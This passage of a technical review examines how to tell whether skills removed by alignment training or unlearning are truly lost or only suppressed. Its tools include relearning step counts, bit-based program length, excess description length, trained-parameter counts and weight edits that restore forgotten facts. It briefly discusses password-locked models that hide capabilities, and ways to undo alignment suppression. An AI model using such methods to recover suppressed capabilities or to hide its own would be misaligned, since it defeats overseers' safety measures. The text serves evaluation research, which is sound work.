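*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of a similar size for a much larger skill. The researchers trained speech-to-text models to imitate the experience of children adopted abroad, who lose their first language and grow up with another. One model trained on German for 8,400 steps and then only on French. Within 4,000 steps of French, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript had fallen to 25.9%. It scored 25.4% when the researchers shuffled the audio information, so it was getting almost nothing from the German speech.

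The researchers taught a model German, trained it for a long time on French, then taught it German again and counted the steps to 70% accuracy. It needed 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had previously learned only French. To check whether this reduction could come from having learned any earlier language, or from features that related languages share, they added a second control that had learned English before French. The German model needed 12.8% fewer steps than this control (95% interval 10.9% to 14.8%), so most of the benefit came from the earlier German rather than from general practice with languages.

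The surviving German was mostly in the layers nearest the audio input, which process basic features of sound. Swapping these layers between the German-French model and the French-only model reduced the difference in relearning speed more than swapping later layers did. This may help explain why the savings were small. To transcribe German again, a model also had to relearn how to turn sounds into German text, and French training had overwritten most of that ability. Even a large advantage in recognizing the sounds would then save only a modest share of the total relearning.

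### A secret that returns in one step

Relearning in very few gradient steps can look like proof that the information was never removed. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a tiny transformer (about 810,000 parameters) to recite a secret, such as a five-digit number. They then edited its weights in different places to suppress the secret, and retrained the model on the secret. It returned with a probability above 90% after one to three steps. They conclude that a secret that comes back in one step "was not removed".

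The step count doesn't establish this, because the direct test didn't include a model that had never learned the secret. Zhou's Fresh facts needed only about four steps, although the model had never seen them. The two models and training settings are too different to compare directly, but Zhou's result shows that a few steps can be enough to teach a short fact from scratch. This is the "lost, but easy to relearn" case from the table of costs and savings. The baseline is also odd, because the unedited model already knew the secret but took two steps, one more than the quickest recovery. A difference of a step or two is therefore very weak evidence of whether the secret was lost or only suppressed.

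Rupa and Andy did include a control in a second test, in which they trained on other text from the same source and never showed the secret. The edited model's probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.3% for 50 steps, and a model starting from random weights stayed below 1.6%, so this training gave no sign that the secret had survived. Their separate evidence that it had is that a simple classifier could still use the model's internal activity to tell the secret's prompt from an ordinary one after the edits.

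### What else changes the count

The learning rate has the most obvious effect on the count, since larger steps usually mean fewer of them. Using the same rate for both models may still be unfair, because a rate that suits one may be too low or too high for the other. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, and compared the best result for each model at each point in training. The once-capable model also relearned faster at every individual rate, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of rate. In Jain and colleagues' counting experiment, the control reached perfect accuracy at only one of the two rates, so the savings can't be calculated for the other.

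Many training runs also raise the learning rate gradually at the start, so the early steps are smaller. Suppose the rate rises steadily from zero to its full value over the first 1,000 steps. A model that relearns in 1,000 steps has taken the equivalent of 500 full-size steps, while a control that needs 1,500 has taken the equivalent of 1,000. The savings are 33% if every step counts equally, but 50% if each step is weighted by its learning rate. Plantinga and colleagues raised the learning rate this way over 1,000 steps when they retrained their models on German.

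The optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight changes, can matter as well. Common optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of earlier gradients. If a tester continues from the state left by alignment training, the first few steps will still partly follow the alignment data. A fresh start has its own peculiarity, because Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its usual size. On the first step the only estimate available is the gradient itself, so the update is

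$$\Delta\theta_1 = -\eta\,\frac{g_1}{|g_1|+\epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g_1)$$

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Nearly every weight then moves by the full step size η, however small its gradient. This would hardly matter over 800 steps, but it could matter a great deal when relearning takes four. Zhou started a new optimizer for every fact and every history, so the effect applied equally to all of them.

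Starting scores can distort the measured savings in either direction. As in the chemistry example, a head start makes the savings to a fixed target look larger. If the tester measures improvement instead, a high starting score makes the savings look smaller because it leaves less room to improve. When Zhou began relearning immediately after the model had learned the facts, the savings were −4.89 nats, which would wrongly imply that knowing a fact makes it harder to learn. The savings were negative because the Learned facts were already close to the maximum score.

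Making the starting scores equal is hard. Zhou found a harsher form of further training that shrank the Learned facts' head start to about 0.09 nats, but it damaged the model so badly that the comparison would have been meaningless. Zhou had also planned to treat two histories as equal if the measured distance between their answers fell below 0.03. Even models with the same history would have failed this test, because those trained with different random seeds were 0.040 apart.

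The choice of target can reverse the result. In the experiment with children's stories, the model in the first row of the table reached 50% twists within 30 steps, while the control needed more than 300, a saving of at least 90%. But the control reached 80% by 3,000 steps, when the other model was still at 75%. The reversal may be noise, since each measurement used so few stories, but a tester who chose the target after seeing the results could have reported either outcome. The gap between Learned and Control facts in Zhou's experiment also shrank with training, from its widest after about two steps to nearly zero by 16.

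One way to avoid choosing a target is to add up the error over the whole relearning run. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, define such a measure as

$$RCD^K = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi^{*}\big]$$

where Φ(θ_t) is the error after t steps of relearning, Φ* is the error of a fully trained model, and K is the length of the run. A larger total means slower relearning. Suppose the error above the minimum is 20, 10, 5 and 0 points at four successive steps for one model, and 20, 19, 18 and 0 for another. Both finish at the same step, but their totals are 35 and 57, so the measure picks up a difference that a count of steps to the target would miss.

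The total still depends on the starting error, and the definition doesn't include a comparison with a model that never learned the material, so a high value may just mean that the material is hard. The total can also depend on the optimizer. Tran and Woo designed an unlearning method to delay relearning, and it worked for image classifiers retrained with plain gradient descent. For an image generator they had to use Adam, and adding their method to two existing ones shortened the delay by about 4%. They attribute the reversal to Adam, though the model and the task had also changed.

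### Small savings and near-total recovery

A saving of about 15% in training steps over learning from scratch is compatible with the experiment in which Zheng and colleagues restored 96% of a model's answers about invented people, because the 96% measures how much came back, not how quickly. The German-French speech model also reached its 70% target, and it needed 86% as many steps as a model that had never been trained on German.

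The type of damage probably differed too. Zheng and colleagues recovered answers about people who were not in the retraining data, so the fault must have been in something all the answers shared. In Zhou's experiment, each copy of the model relearned a single fact from sentences that stated it. Zhou didn't test whether relearning some facts would bring back the rest, so the small savings don't rule out a shared fault. But they show that directly retraining a fact can take nearly as long as teaching it for the first time, even when the model has kept some trace of it.

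Under the decision rule in the chemistry example, a skill counts as lost if restoring it takes at least four fifths as much training as the control needs. By that standard, the speech model had lost its German. Its 14.3% saving is far too consistent across training runs to be chance, so some trace of German remained, but too little to make relearning much faster. Most of Jain and colleagues' counting models fall at or near the suppressed end, and those that needed 3,000 steps are in between.

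None of these experiments measured a skill that ordinary alignment training had suppressed in a commercial model, so they don't show where on this scale the alignment tax usually falls. The aligned chemistry model needs 50 steps to reach 78% if the savings are 94%, but 680 steps if they are 15%. A tester who allowed 800 steps and reported only the final score would record the same recovery in both cases.

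## Measuring the cost of recovery in bits and parameters

The best prompt took the aligned chemistry model to 70%, and fine-tuning on 100 questions took it to 78%. It is hard to say how much more help the questions gave than the prompt, because a prompt can be one sentence or five long worked examples, and 100 questions can contain a lot of chemistry or very little. Testers can also train a small set of extra weights, which contain no text. Information theory provides a common unit for all three, the bit. The cost of a recovery is the number of bits a tester would have to send to someone who already has the aligned model so that they could produce the recovered one.

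Gradient steps can't be converted into bits, because someone who has received the 100 questions can train on them for any number of steps without receiving more information. A limit in bits therefore restricts information but not computing time.

The number of bits needed to send a text depends on how predictable the text is. If the sender and receiver run the same language model, and the model gives the next token a probability p, an efficient code needs about −log₂ p bits for that token. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The total for a text is the model's total loss on it, measured in bits, so chemistry questions take few bits to send if the model already predicts chemistry text well. Trained weights are simpler to count, because a number stored at 16-bit precision takes 16 bits.

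### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use this unit to define the superficial alignment hypothesis precisely. The hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Different researchers had defended it by showing that a model can be adapted with a few fine-tuning examples, with changes to very few weights, or with only a prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all three as ways of writing a short program.

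They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that had to answer chemistry questions from nothing would be enormous, because it would have to contain both English and chemistry. The useful quantity is the length of the shortest program that may also call on a model with weights θ:

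$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits can bring it to performance δ on that task. If a program of 23,000 bits takes the aligned model to 78% on the chemistry test, the model is (23,000, 78%)-adaptable to it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis as the claim that pretrained models are adaptable, with a small b and a high δ, to many tasks that would otherwise need very long programs.

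Each method of adapting a model becomes a Python script plus a file:

- For a prompt, the file holds the compressed text, and the script unpacks it and places it before every question.
- For fine-tuning examples, the file holds the compressed examples. The script unpacks them, trains the model on them and then runs the trained model.
- For an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained in advance, the file holds those weights.

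The most common adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the smallest version needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At 16 bits each, that is still about 131,000 bits for one matrix, and a model has hundreds of such matrices.

The scripts count towards the program's length, but standard software libraries do not. Neither does the work of finding the program, however many prompts or training runs it took. The script alone takes between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, depending on the method.

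### What a few thousand bits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark), translation from English to French, and instruction following. Without help, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt too, its compressed text took up only about 650 bits.

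Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as much information as it took to score 6 points lower. A tester who set the target at 72% would therefore conclude that this skill takes very little information to bring out, but one who set it at 78% might not.

Post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, greatly reduced the number of bits needed to reach high scores. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, 67.6%. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it reachable with far fewer bits. But the post-training data included material for the same mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks,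 which they acknowledge may explain part of the effect.

All these lengths are upper bounds on the shortest program that recovers the capability, because a shorter one may exist and no general procedure can find the shortest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find shorter programs by combining a few examples with a few trained weights. This failed, and they couldn't tell whether their earlier programs were already close to the shortest possible or the new method was poor.

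They also found no principled value of b below which a change counts as superficial, so they report the whole curve of score against length. The decision rule for a recovery test is equally arbitrary whether the budget is measured in bits or in examples.

An earlier definition of "superficial" depended on where in the model a change happens. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) changed only the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into token probabilities. Training this layer of a Llama 2 base model to imitate the chat version reproduced all of the improvement in safety and, on average, 58% of the improvement in mathematics. They count the rest as deeper knowledge.

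A change confined to one layer can still contain a lot of information. The output layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has about 131 million weights, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on mathematics, they got long programs with low scores.

### The alignment tax in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured skills that models gained from adaptation. Their definition also gives a natural measure of a loss, which is how much longer the shortest program becomes after alignment training:

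$$\text{Tax}_{\text{bits}}(\delta) = C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{aligned}}) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{reference}})$$

Suppose that in the chemistry example a script takes 3,000 bits, or 3,700 with a prompt. Suppose also that the best prompt compresses to 1,000 bits and each fine-tuning question with its answer compresses to 200 bits. With these numbers, the tax depends on the target.

| Target | Aligned model | Reference model | Tax in bits |
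|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,000 (script only) | 3,000 | 0 |
| 70% | 4,700 (script and prompt) | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 78% | 23,000 (script and 100 questions) | 3,000 | 20,000 |

The usual measure of alignment tax reports the whole loss as one number, 20 points. The table shows that recovering the first ten points takes very little, and recovering the next eight takes about twelve times as much.

The tax in bits can be negative. To reach 67.6% in mathematics, Olmo3-7B needed a program almost 5 million bits shorter after post-training than before. The same training might still have lengthened the programs needed for other skills, which would have to be measured separately.

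To tell whether the skill was suppressed or lost, we have to compare the aligned model's 20,000 bits with the number needed by a control that never learned the skill. The control took 1,600 questions to go from 60% to 78%. It also predicts chemistry less well, so suppose each question takes 250 bits to encode for it. The control then needs 400,000 bits, and the aligned model needs 5% as many. Counting examples gave about 6%. The figure in bits is slightly lower because material the aligned model can already predict takes fewer bits to encode.

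The difference between two upper bounds isn't necessarily an upper bound. This matters little for the tax, because the reference model reaches 78% with only a 3,000-bit script, so the table overstates the bits it needs by at most 3,000. The problem can be serious in the comparison with the control. If the tester searched hard for a way to restore the aligned model with few bits, but taught the control with the first method that worked, the bit count for the control would be too high and the skill would look more suppressed than it is.

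The tax also can't be much larger than the length of the difference between the aligned and reference weights, because a program could contain that difference and use it to turn the aligned model back into the reference model. Researchers have compressed the weight changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter, or about 3 billion bits for a model with 3 billion parameters. The training data is often a much shorter description of the change. The whole set of mathematics training data that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used takes about 30 million bits.

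A short program that restores a capability can also be very hard to find. The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built needed only the password to show their full capability, and a password might take about 100 bits to write down. If those bits were random, someone who knew the password could still restore the capability with just 100 bits, but a tester who didn't know it would face about 10³⁰ possibilities, far too many to try.

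### Counting only what the model absorbs

A program's length includes everything in its examples, whether or not the model learns anything from it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that counts only what helps the model with new examples. The measure is meant to show whether fine-tuning elicits an existing skill or teaches a new one.

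They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model and have agreed on every detail of the training procedure. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers, and she does this by sending him the answers one at a time:

1. Both run the current model on the next question, which gives a probability for every possible answer.
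2. Alice uses these probabilities to encode the correct answer. It takes few bits if the model expected that answer and many if it didn't.
3. Bob decodes the answer, and both train their copies on it in exactly the same way.

The total Alice sends is the sum of the model's losses, each measured just before the model trains on that answer. Bob can then repeat the training as often as he likes at no further cost. Even the fully trained model will find new answers somewhat surprising, and that remaining surprise is information the model has not absorbed. Subtracting it gives the excess description length, or EDL:

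$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^{*})$$

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ before the model trains on that pair, θ* is the final set of weights, and L_test is the final model's average loss on held-out questions.

Alice never sends weights, yet Bob ends up with the trained model, so the answers must contain the information that distinguishes it from the original. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a closely related quantity, the regret, which subtracts the final model's loss on the training answers instead of its loss on new ones. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the regret is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights.

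Yang and colleagues note that EDL needs a test set, so it doesn't measure a model's complexity from the training run alone. But the test set is an advantage in a recovery test, because it lets EDL exclude memorized answers. Suppose a model memorizes 100 random answers to four-option questions. Alice has to send about 200 bits, and the regret is also about 200 bits because the final model can recite every answer. The EDL is about zero because the memorized answers don't help the model with new questions.

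EDL and program length are both measured in bits, but EDL doesn't count the questions, which the protocol gives to Bob. A self-contained program has to include them. This matters for chemistry, where a long question can itself teach some chemistry. An EDL figure may therefore be far smaller than the length of a program that trains on the same examples.

### Two runs with the same start and finish

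In two hypothetical fine-tuning runs on eight examples each, both models start with a loss of 2.0 bits per answer and finish with a test loss of 0.4 bits.

| Run | Loss on each example, in bits | Sum | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Slow | 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 10.2 | 7.0 |

In both rows the subtracted term is 8 × 0.4, or 3.2 bits. Comparing losses before and after training would not distinguish the runs, but the slow model absorbed about four times as much information to make the same improvement. The quick model seems to have needed one example to identify the task, as one would expect if it already had the skill.

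Besides total EDL, Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start because the first few examples provide nearly all the useful information. In teaching, it can rise at first because later examples help the model make sense of what it has begun to learn. The same two runs show both patterns if we suppose that a tester stops each run early and that the test loss at that point equals the loss on the next example.

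| Training examples | EDL per example, quick run | EDL per example, slow run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.88 |

In the slow run, EDL per example peaks at 1.00 after seven examples and then falls. It would keep falling with further training because little is left to learn.

Donoway and colleagues derive the rise and fall from a simple model of teaching. A task has K separate concepts, each equally likely to come up, and seeing one example of a concept lowers the loss on it by Δ bits from then on. On average,

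$$\text{EDL per example} \approx \Delta \cdot \frac{1 - e^{-u} - u\,e^{-u}}{u}$$

Here u is n/K, the average number of examples per concept. With 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, EDL per example is about 0.09 bits after 20 examples, peaks at 0.30 after about 179, and falls to 0.10 after 1,000. A tester whose smallest training set had 200 examples would see only the falling part of the curve, and could mistake teaching for elicitation. The smallest sets therefore have to be small enough to show the rise.

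A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average, but a surprising answer can carry more. If a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 possible rules for a task, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a particular question, the answer "yes" carries 10 bits and eliminates the other 1,023 rules. In this way, one example could bring back a whole skill, provided the model already contains the right rule.

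### Checks on the measurement

A low EDL is informative only if the score has recovered. A model whose loss stays at 2.0 bits throughout training has an EDL of zero because it has learned nothing. Donoway and colleagues therefore describe elicitation as a small EDL relative to the improvement. The simplest fair comparison is to train the aligned model and the control to the same test loss and compare how many bits each absorbed. The two models also need to start from about the same loss. Otherwise the tester has to measure the control over the same range of loss as the aligned model, as when counting examples.

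EDL also depends on the training procedure. The same model could produce both the quick and slow runs if trained at two learning rates, because its loss stays high for longer when it takes very small steps. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently a procedure extracts information, and recommend keeping the procedure fixed across comparisons. As with counts of gradient steps, though, a tester should try several learning rates for each model.

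Learning the answer format can make teaching look like elicitation. Suppose the expected answer is "The answer is B" and the model would normally write just "B". The extra words take many bits to encode at first and almost none after a few examples. EDL per example then starts high and falls quickly, even if the model has no knowledge of chemistry and will need hundreds of questions to learn any. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. This matters particularly for aligned models, because part of their apparent alignment tax may be a change of format, as in Yuan's extraction task.

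The tester can check the measurement by shuffling the answers among the questions before training. This leaves nothing about chemistry to learn, so EDL should be close to zero however long the training lasts. Donoway and colleagues report that it does fall to near zero in their experiments. A negative EDL is a sign that the model has overfitted. For example, if 100 shuffled four-option answers take 200 bits to encode and the final test loss has risen to 2.3 bits per answer, EDL is 200 − 230 = −30 bits.

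The shuffled run can also help measure the effect of format. The proof that EDL is zero assumes that the model starts by giving each of the four letters a probability of one quarter. If the model instead puts half its probability on something other than a letter, the first answer takes 3 bits to encode instead of 2. Training on shuffled answers can correct this as well as training on real ones, so any clearly positive EDL in the shuffled run probably comes from format. A tester could compare it with the EDL in the real run.

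The best evidence that EDL tracks what a model already knew is an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, before fine-tuning them on the target task. This reduced the information the task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. *Bits That Count*, which measures EDL across several model families and kinds of task, similarly reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching, in many cases only a few bits in a single example.

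The intervention shows that prior knowledge reduces the number of bits or parameters needed to bring out a skill. Related knowledge can also reduce that number, so a low number does not prove that the model previously had that particular skill.

### Cheap to learn without having been known

As an example of this problem, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) trained models of 20 million to 300 million parameters with all documents from one domain (astronomy, the programming language Rust, or Chinese) removed, then trained them on the missing material. Eleven of the 12 models closed half of the accuracy gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the domain tokens that a model starting from random weights needed.

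These models had never learned the subjects, so there was nothing to recover. But a tester who used random weights as the baseline and a cut-off of one fifth would have called all 11 skills suppressed. The measurements here are in tokens, but a random-weight baseline would mislead in the same way if they were in bits.

In another experiment, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on web text but left out the training signal for predicting the name of each country's capital. The sentences containing those names remained in the text. Late in training, the researchers restored the signal. Learning the capitals from the final checkpoint took the two models only 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that learning them from the beginning took.

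This study also includes a version of the shuffled-answer check, in which the researchers assigned the capitals to the wrong countries. Starting from the final checkpoint, models needed 12 times as many tokens to learn the wrong pairs as the true ones. Starting from random weights, they needed only 1.3 times as many. The trained models must therefore have had some knowledge that favoured the true pairs, perhaps from reading the sentences, although nobody had trained them to give the answers. Shuffling real facts keeps the names and format the same, so it isolates the advantage of the correct pairing, much as Zhou's Control facts did for single invented facts.

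Information theory can also measure what remains in the model, rather than what a tester has to add. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) applies this approach to unlearning, deriving an upper limit on how much a model's output reveals about a sensitive answer and a lower limit on how much information about it remains in the model's internal activity. The output limit can be close to zero while the internal one isn't, because the final part of the model can hide what the earlier layers compute. That would be evidence against complete erasure, but it wouldn't show how much a tester would have to add to recover the answer.

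### Counting trained parameters

The number of weights a tester has to train is a cruder measure than bits but easier to obtain. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) connected the two early on. The researchers trained only about 200 numbers, which a fixed random matrix mapped to changes in all the weights, to adapt the language model RoBERTa to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Storing those numbers takes less than a kilobyte. They interpreted the count as the length of the shortest description of the task for someone who already has the pretrained model.

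*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measured how performance grows with the number of trained parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship across several model families, sizes and types of task.

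At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits and 10,000 can hold at most 160,000. Like program length, these figures are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might do the same with fewer. The actual amount of information is probably much lower. Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning once they have to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when eliciting a capability, or about 1 bit when teaching one. The researchers have no theoretical explanation for these thresholds.

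The count also depends heavily on the training method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces an adapter called TinyLoRA, in which each trained number controls the strength of a fixed random change to many weights at once. Before training with TinyLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% on the same school mathematics benchmark. The table gives its score afterwards.

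| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up only 208 bits, which was enough to raise the score by 15 points. With supervised fine-tuning, Morris and colleagues needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that a written solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is correct, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to store them all. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and learns only whether each was right, which is at most 1 bit per solution.

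A tester who trained 13 parameters with supervised fine-tuning would have found a gain of 7 points, less than half the gain possible with that many parameters. Testers can't yet use EDL to compare the two methods, because Donoway and colleagues developed it only for supervised fine-tuning.

Some of the 15-point gain may not reflect mathematical ability. In a separate comparison, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on this benchmark, a figure taken from another study. Training 13 parameters added less than 4 points to that baseline. The difference in evaluation setup alone seems to account for about 12 points, and a small adapter might learn to compensate for an unfavourable setup, for example by writing answers in the format the scorer requires. Morris and colleagues also mention evidence that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems,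 which would make the skill unusually easy to bring out.

These studies measured how much information or how many parameters a model needed to improve through fine-tuning. They usually started from a pretrained model or one that already followed instructions, and none of them measured a loss from alignment training. The 95% in the NeurIPS paper is a share of the improvement from fine-tuning. It doesn't measure how much of a lost capability came back, because the target was the fully fine-tuned model's score, which the pretrained model had never reached.

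The low bit counts may not carry over to the alignment tax. A pretrained model often fails a test because it doesn't answer in the expected way, and a few hundred bits can correct that. An aligned model already answers questions, so fewer of its missing points may be recoverable this way. Researchers would have to measure the tax in bits on an aligned model to find out.

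## Restoring a skill by editing the weights

A tester who has a model's weights from before and after alignment training can try to restore a lost skill without using any examples of it, by removing part of the change that training made to the weights. This edit uses no chemistry questions, for example, so it can't reteach chemistry the way fine-tuning can. But it moves the aligned model's weights towards those of the earlier model, which had the skill, so the recovered skill may come from the earlier weights.

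### Facts that disappear and return

The clearest evidence comes from the experiment by Palit and colleagues in which a model lost facts about invented people and then regained many of them. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, until it recalled all their facts. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The possible answers for each attribute were split in half between the groups, so people in group A were born in different cities from people in group B. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

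Recall of group A fell to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered without any further training on those facts, and then declined slowly. Recall of group B barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly and neither collapsed.

At the lowest point of the collapse, the researchers also ranked only the answers in group A's half. The right answer came first for 86% of the facts, compared with 1% to 2% for guessing. The model could still match each person to the right city within group A's half, but it now ranked cities from the other half higher.

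### A shared shift and a slow drift

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler memory that shows the same collapse, recovery and decline. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which stands for the answer. The keys share a common part, much as all questions about birthplaces share most of their wording:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

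Here μ is the common part, e_i is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first weight matrix turns the key into an internal state. A normalization step rescales that state to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into a score for each possible answer. Transformers use the same kind of normalization.

Fine-tuning on the new facts then has three effects:

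1. **A shift hides the old facts.** At first, all the new facts call for more probability on group B's half. Because the keys overlap, correcting a new fact also moves every old one. The internal state h_a of each old fact changes at a rate of about −α δ̄, where δ̄ is the average gradient of the new facts' error. Every old fact gets the same push, so group A's answers lose to group B's, but the differences among group A's facts survive.
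2. **Normalization withdraws the shift.** The state has a fixed length, so a larger shared part leaves less room for the part specific to each fact. Early on this helps, because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift gets in their way, and further training on them shrinks it. The old facts return as a side effect.
3. **Individual facts drift.** Each new fact also moves each old fact slightly in its own direction. Nothing in the training reverses these small changes, so they accumulate.

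The size of the shift, s, follows the equation

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

where d is the number of dimensions and σ is the size of the specific part. The two γ terms measure how strongly the shared direction and the specific parts favour the right answers to the new facts. Only the bracket in the numerator can change sign. At first γ_ind is negative, so the shift grows. The shared direction can move answers into the right half but can't choose among them, so γ_sh soon falls to nearly zero. When γ_ind turns positive, the shift shrinks.

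Without the normalization step, the collapse in the simple memory was permanent. With normalization, removing only the part of the update that acts on μ raised recall of group A from 17% to 100% when recall was lowest. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised recall from 55% to 91%. Drift accounts for the 9 points not recovered.

The transformer behaved similarly. When the researchers subtracted the average change in answer scores across group A's facts about the same attribute, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

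The simple memory also suggests why fine-tuning on some old facts can revive others, as in the held-out tests. Replaying 16 of its 128 old facts during training raised the lowest point in recall of the other facts from 17% to 50%. Their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%, because replaying one fact counteracts the shared shift but does little to correct another fact's drift.

### Removing one direction

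Palit and colleagues then tried the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled, and fine-tuned it on new facts with different answers. One run used facts about invented people, and the other used facts about real products and their manufacturers.

Singular value decomposition writes the update to a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, in order of size:

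$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each piece detects one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output. All the new facts share the shift, so it should dominate the largest piece early in fine-tuning. The researchers removed the largest piece, about 15% of a typical update by squared size, from the updates to all 112 matrices in the model's main layers. As a control, they subtracted a random piece of the same size. The recovery fractions in the table use the original 87% as the reference.

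| New facts | Step | Recall of old facts | Largest piece removed | Random piece removed | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 0.83 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 0.65 |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 1.07 |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 0.75 |

Removing the largest piece restored most of the lost recall in every case, and removing the random piece made no difference. The fraction above 1 is probably due to a change in format. In the first 30 steps, fine-tuning had raised recall to about 93% by teaching the model to continue with an answer instead of other text.

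The edit also removed some of the new learning, cutting recall of the facts about invented people from 90% to 40% at step 400. The edit might only return the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, so the researchers compared edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of new facts. In the run on real products, when each recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73%.

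Without any edit, the model's recall of the old facts partly recovered in the run on invented people but kept declining in the run on real products. The invented people had random employers and cities, so their names gave no clue to the answer. Once the shift had moved the model's answers into the right set, it stopped helping, and training undid it. Product names do give a clue, since a car model suggests a carmaker. The shared direction kept helping the model choose among manufacturers, so training never undid the shift. Palit and colleagues caution that the two kinds of facts differ in other ways too, and that they tested only one pretrained model.

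Alignment training may be more like the run on products, because features of a request often predict the desired response, as when a dangerous request calls for a refusal. If so, a suppressed skill would stay hidden however long training continued, so waiting for it to return would not be a useful test.

### When one drop contains both kinds of loss

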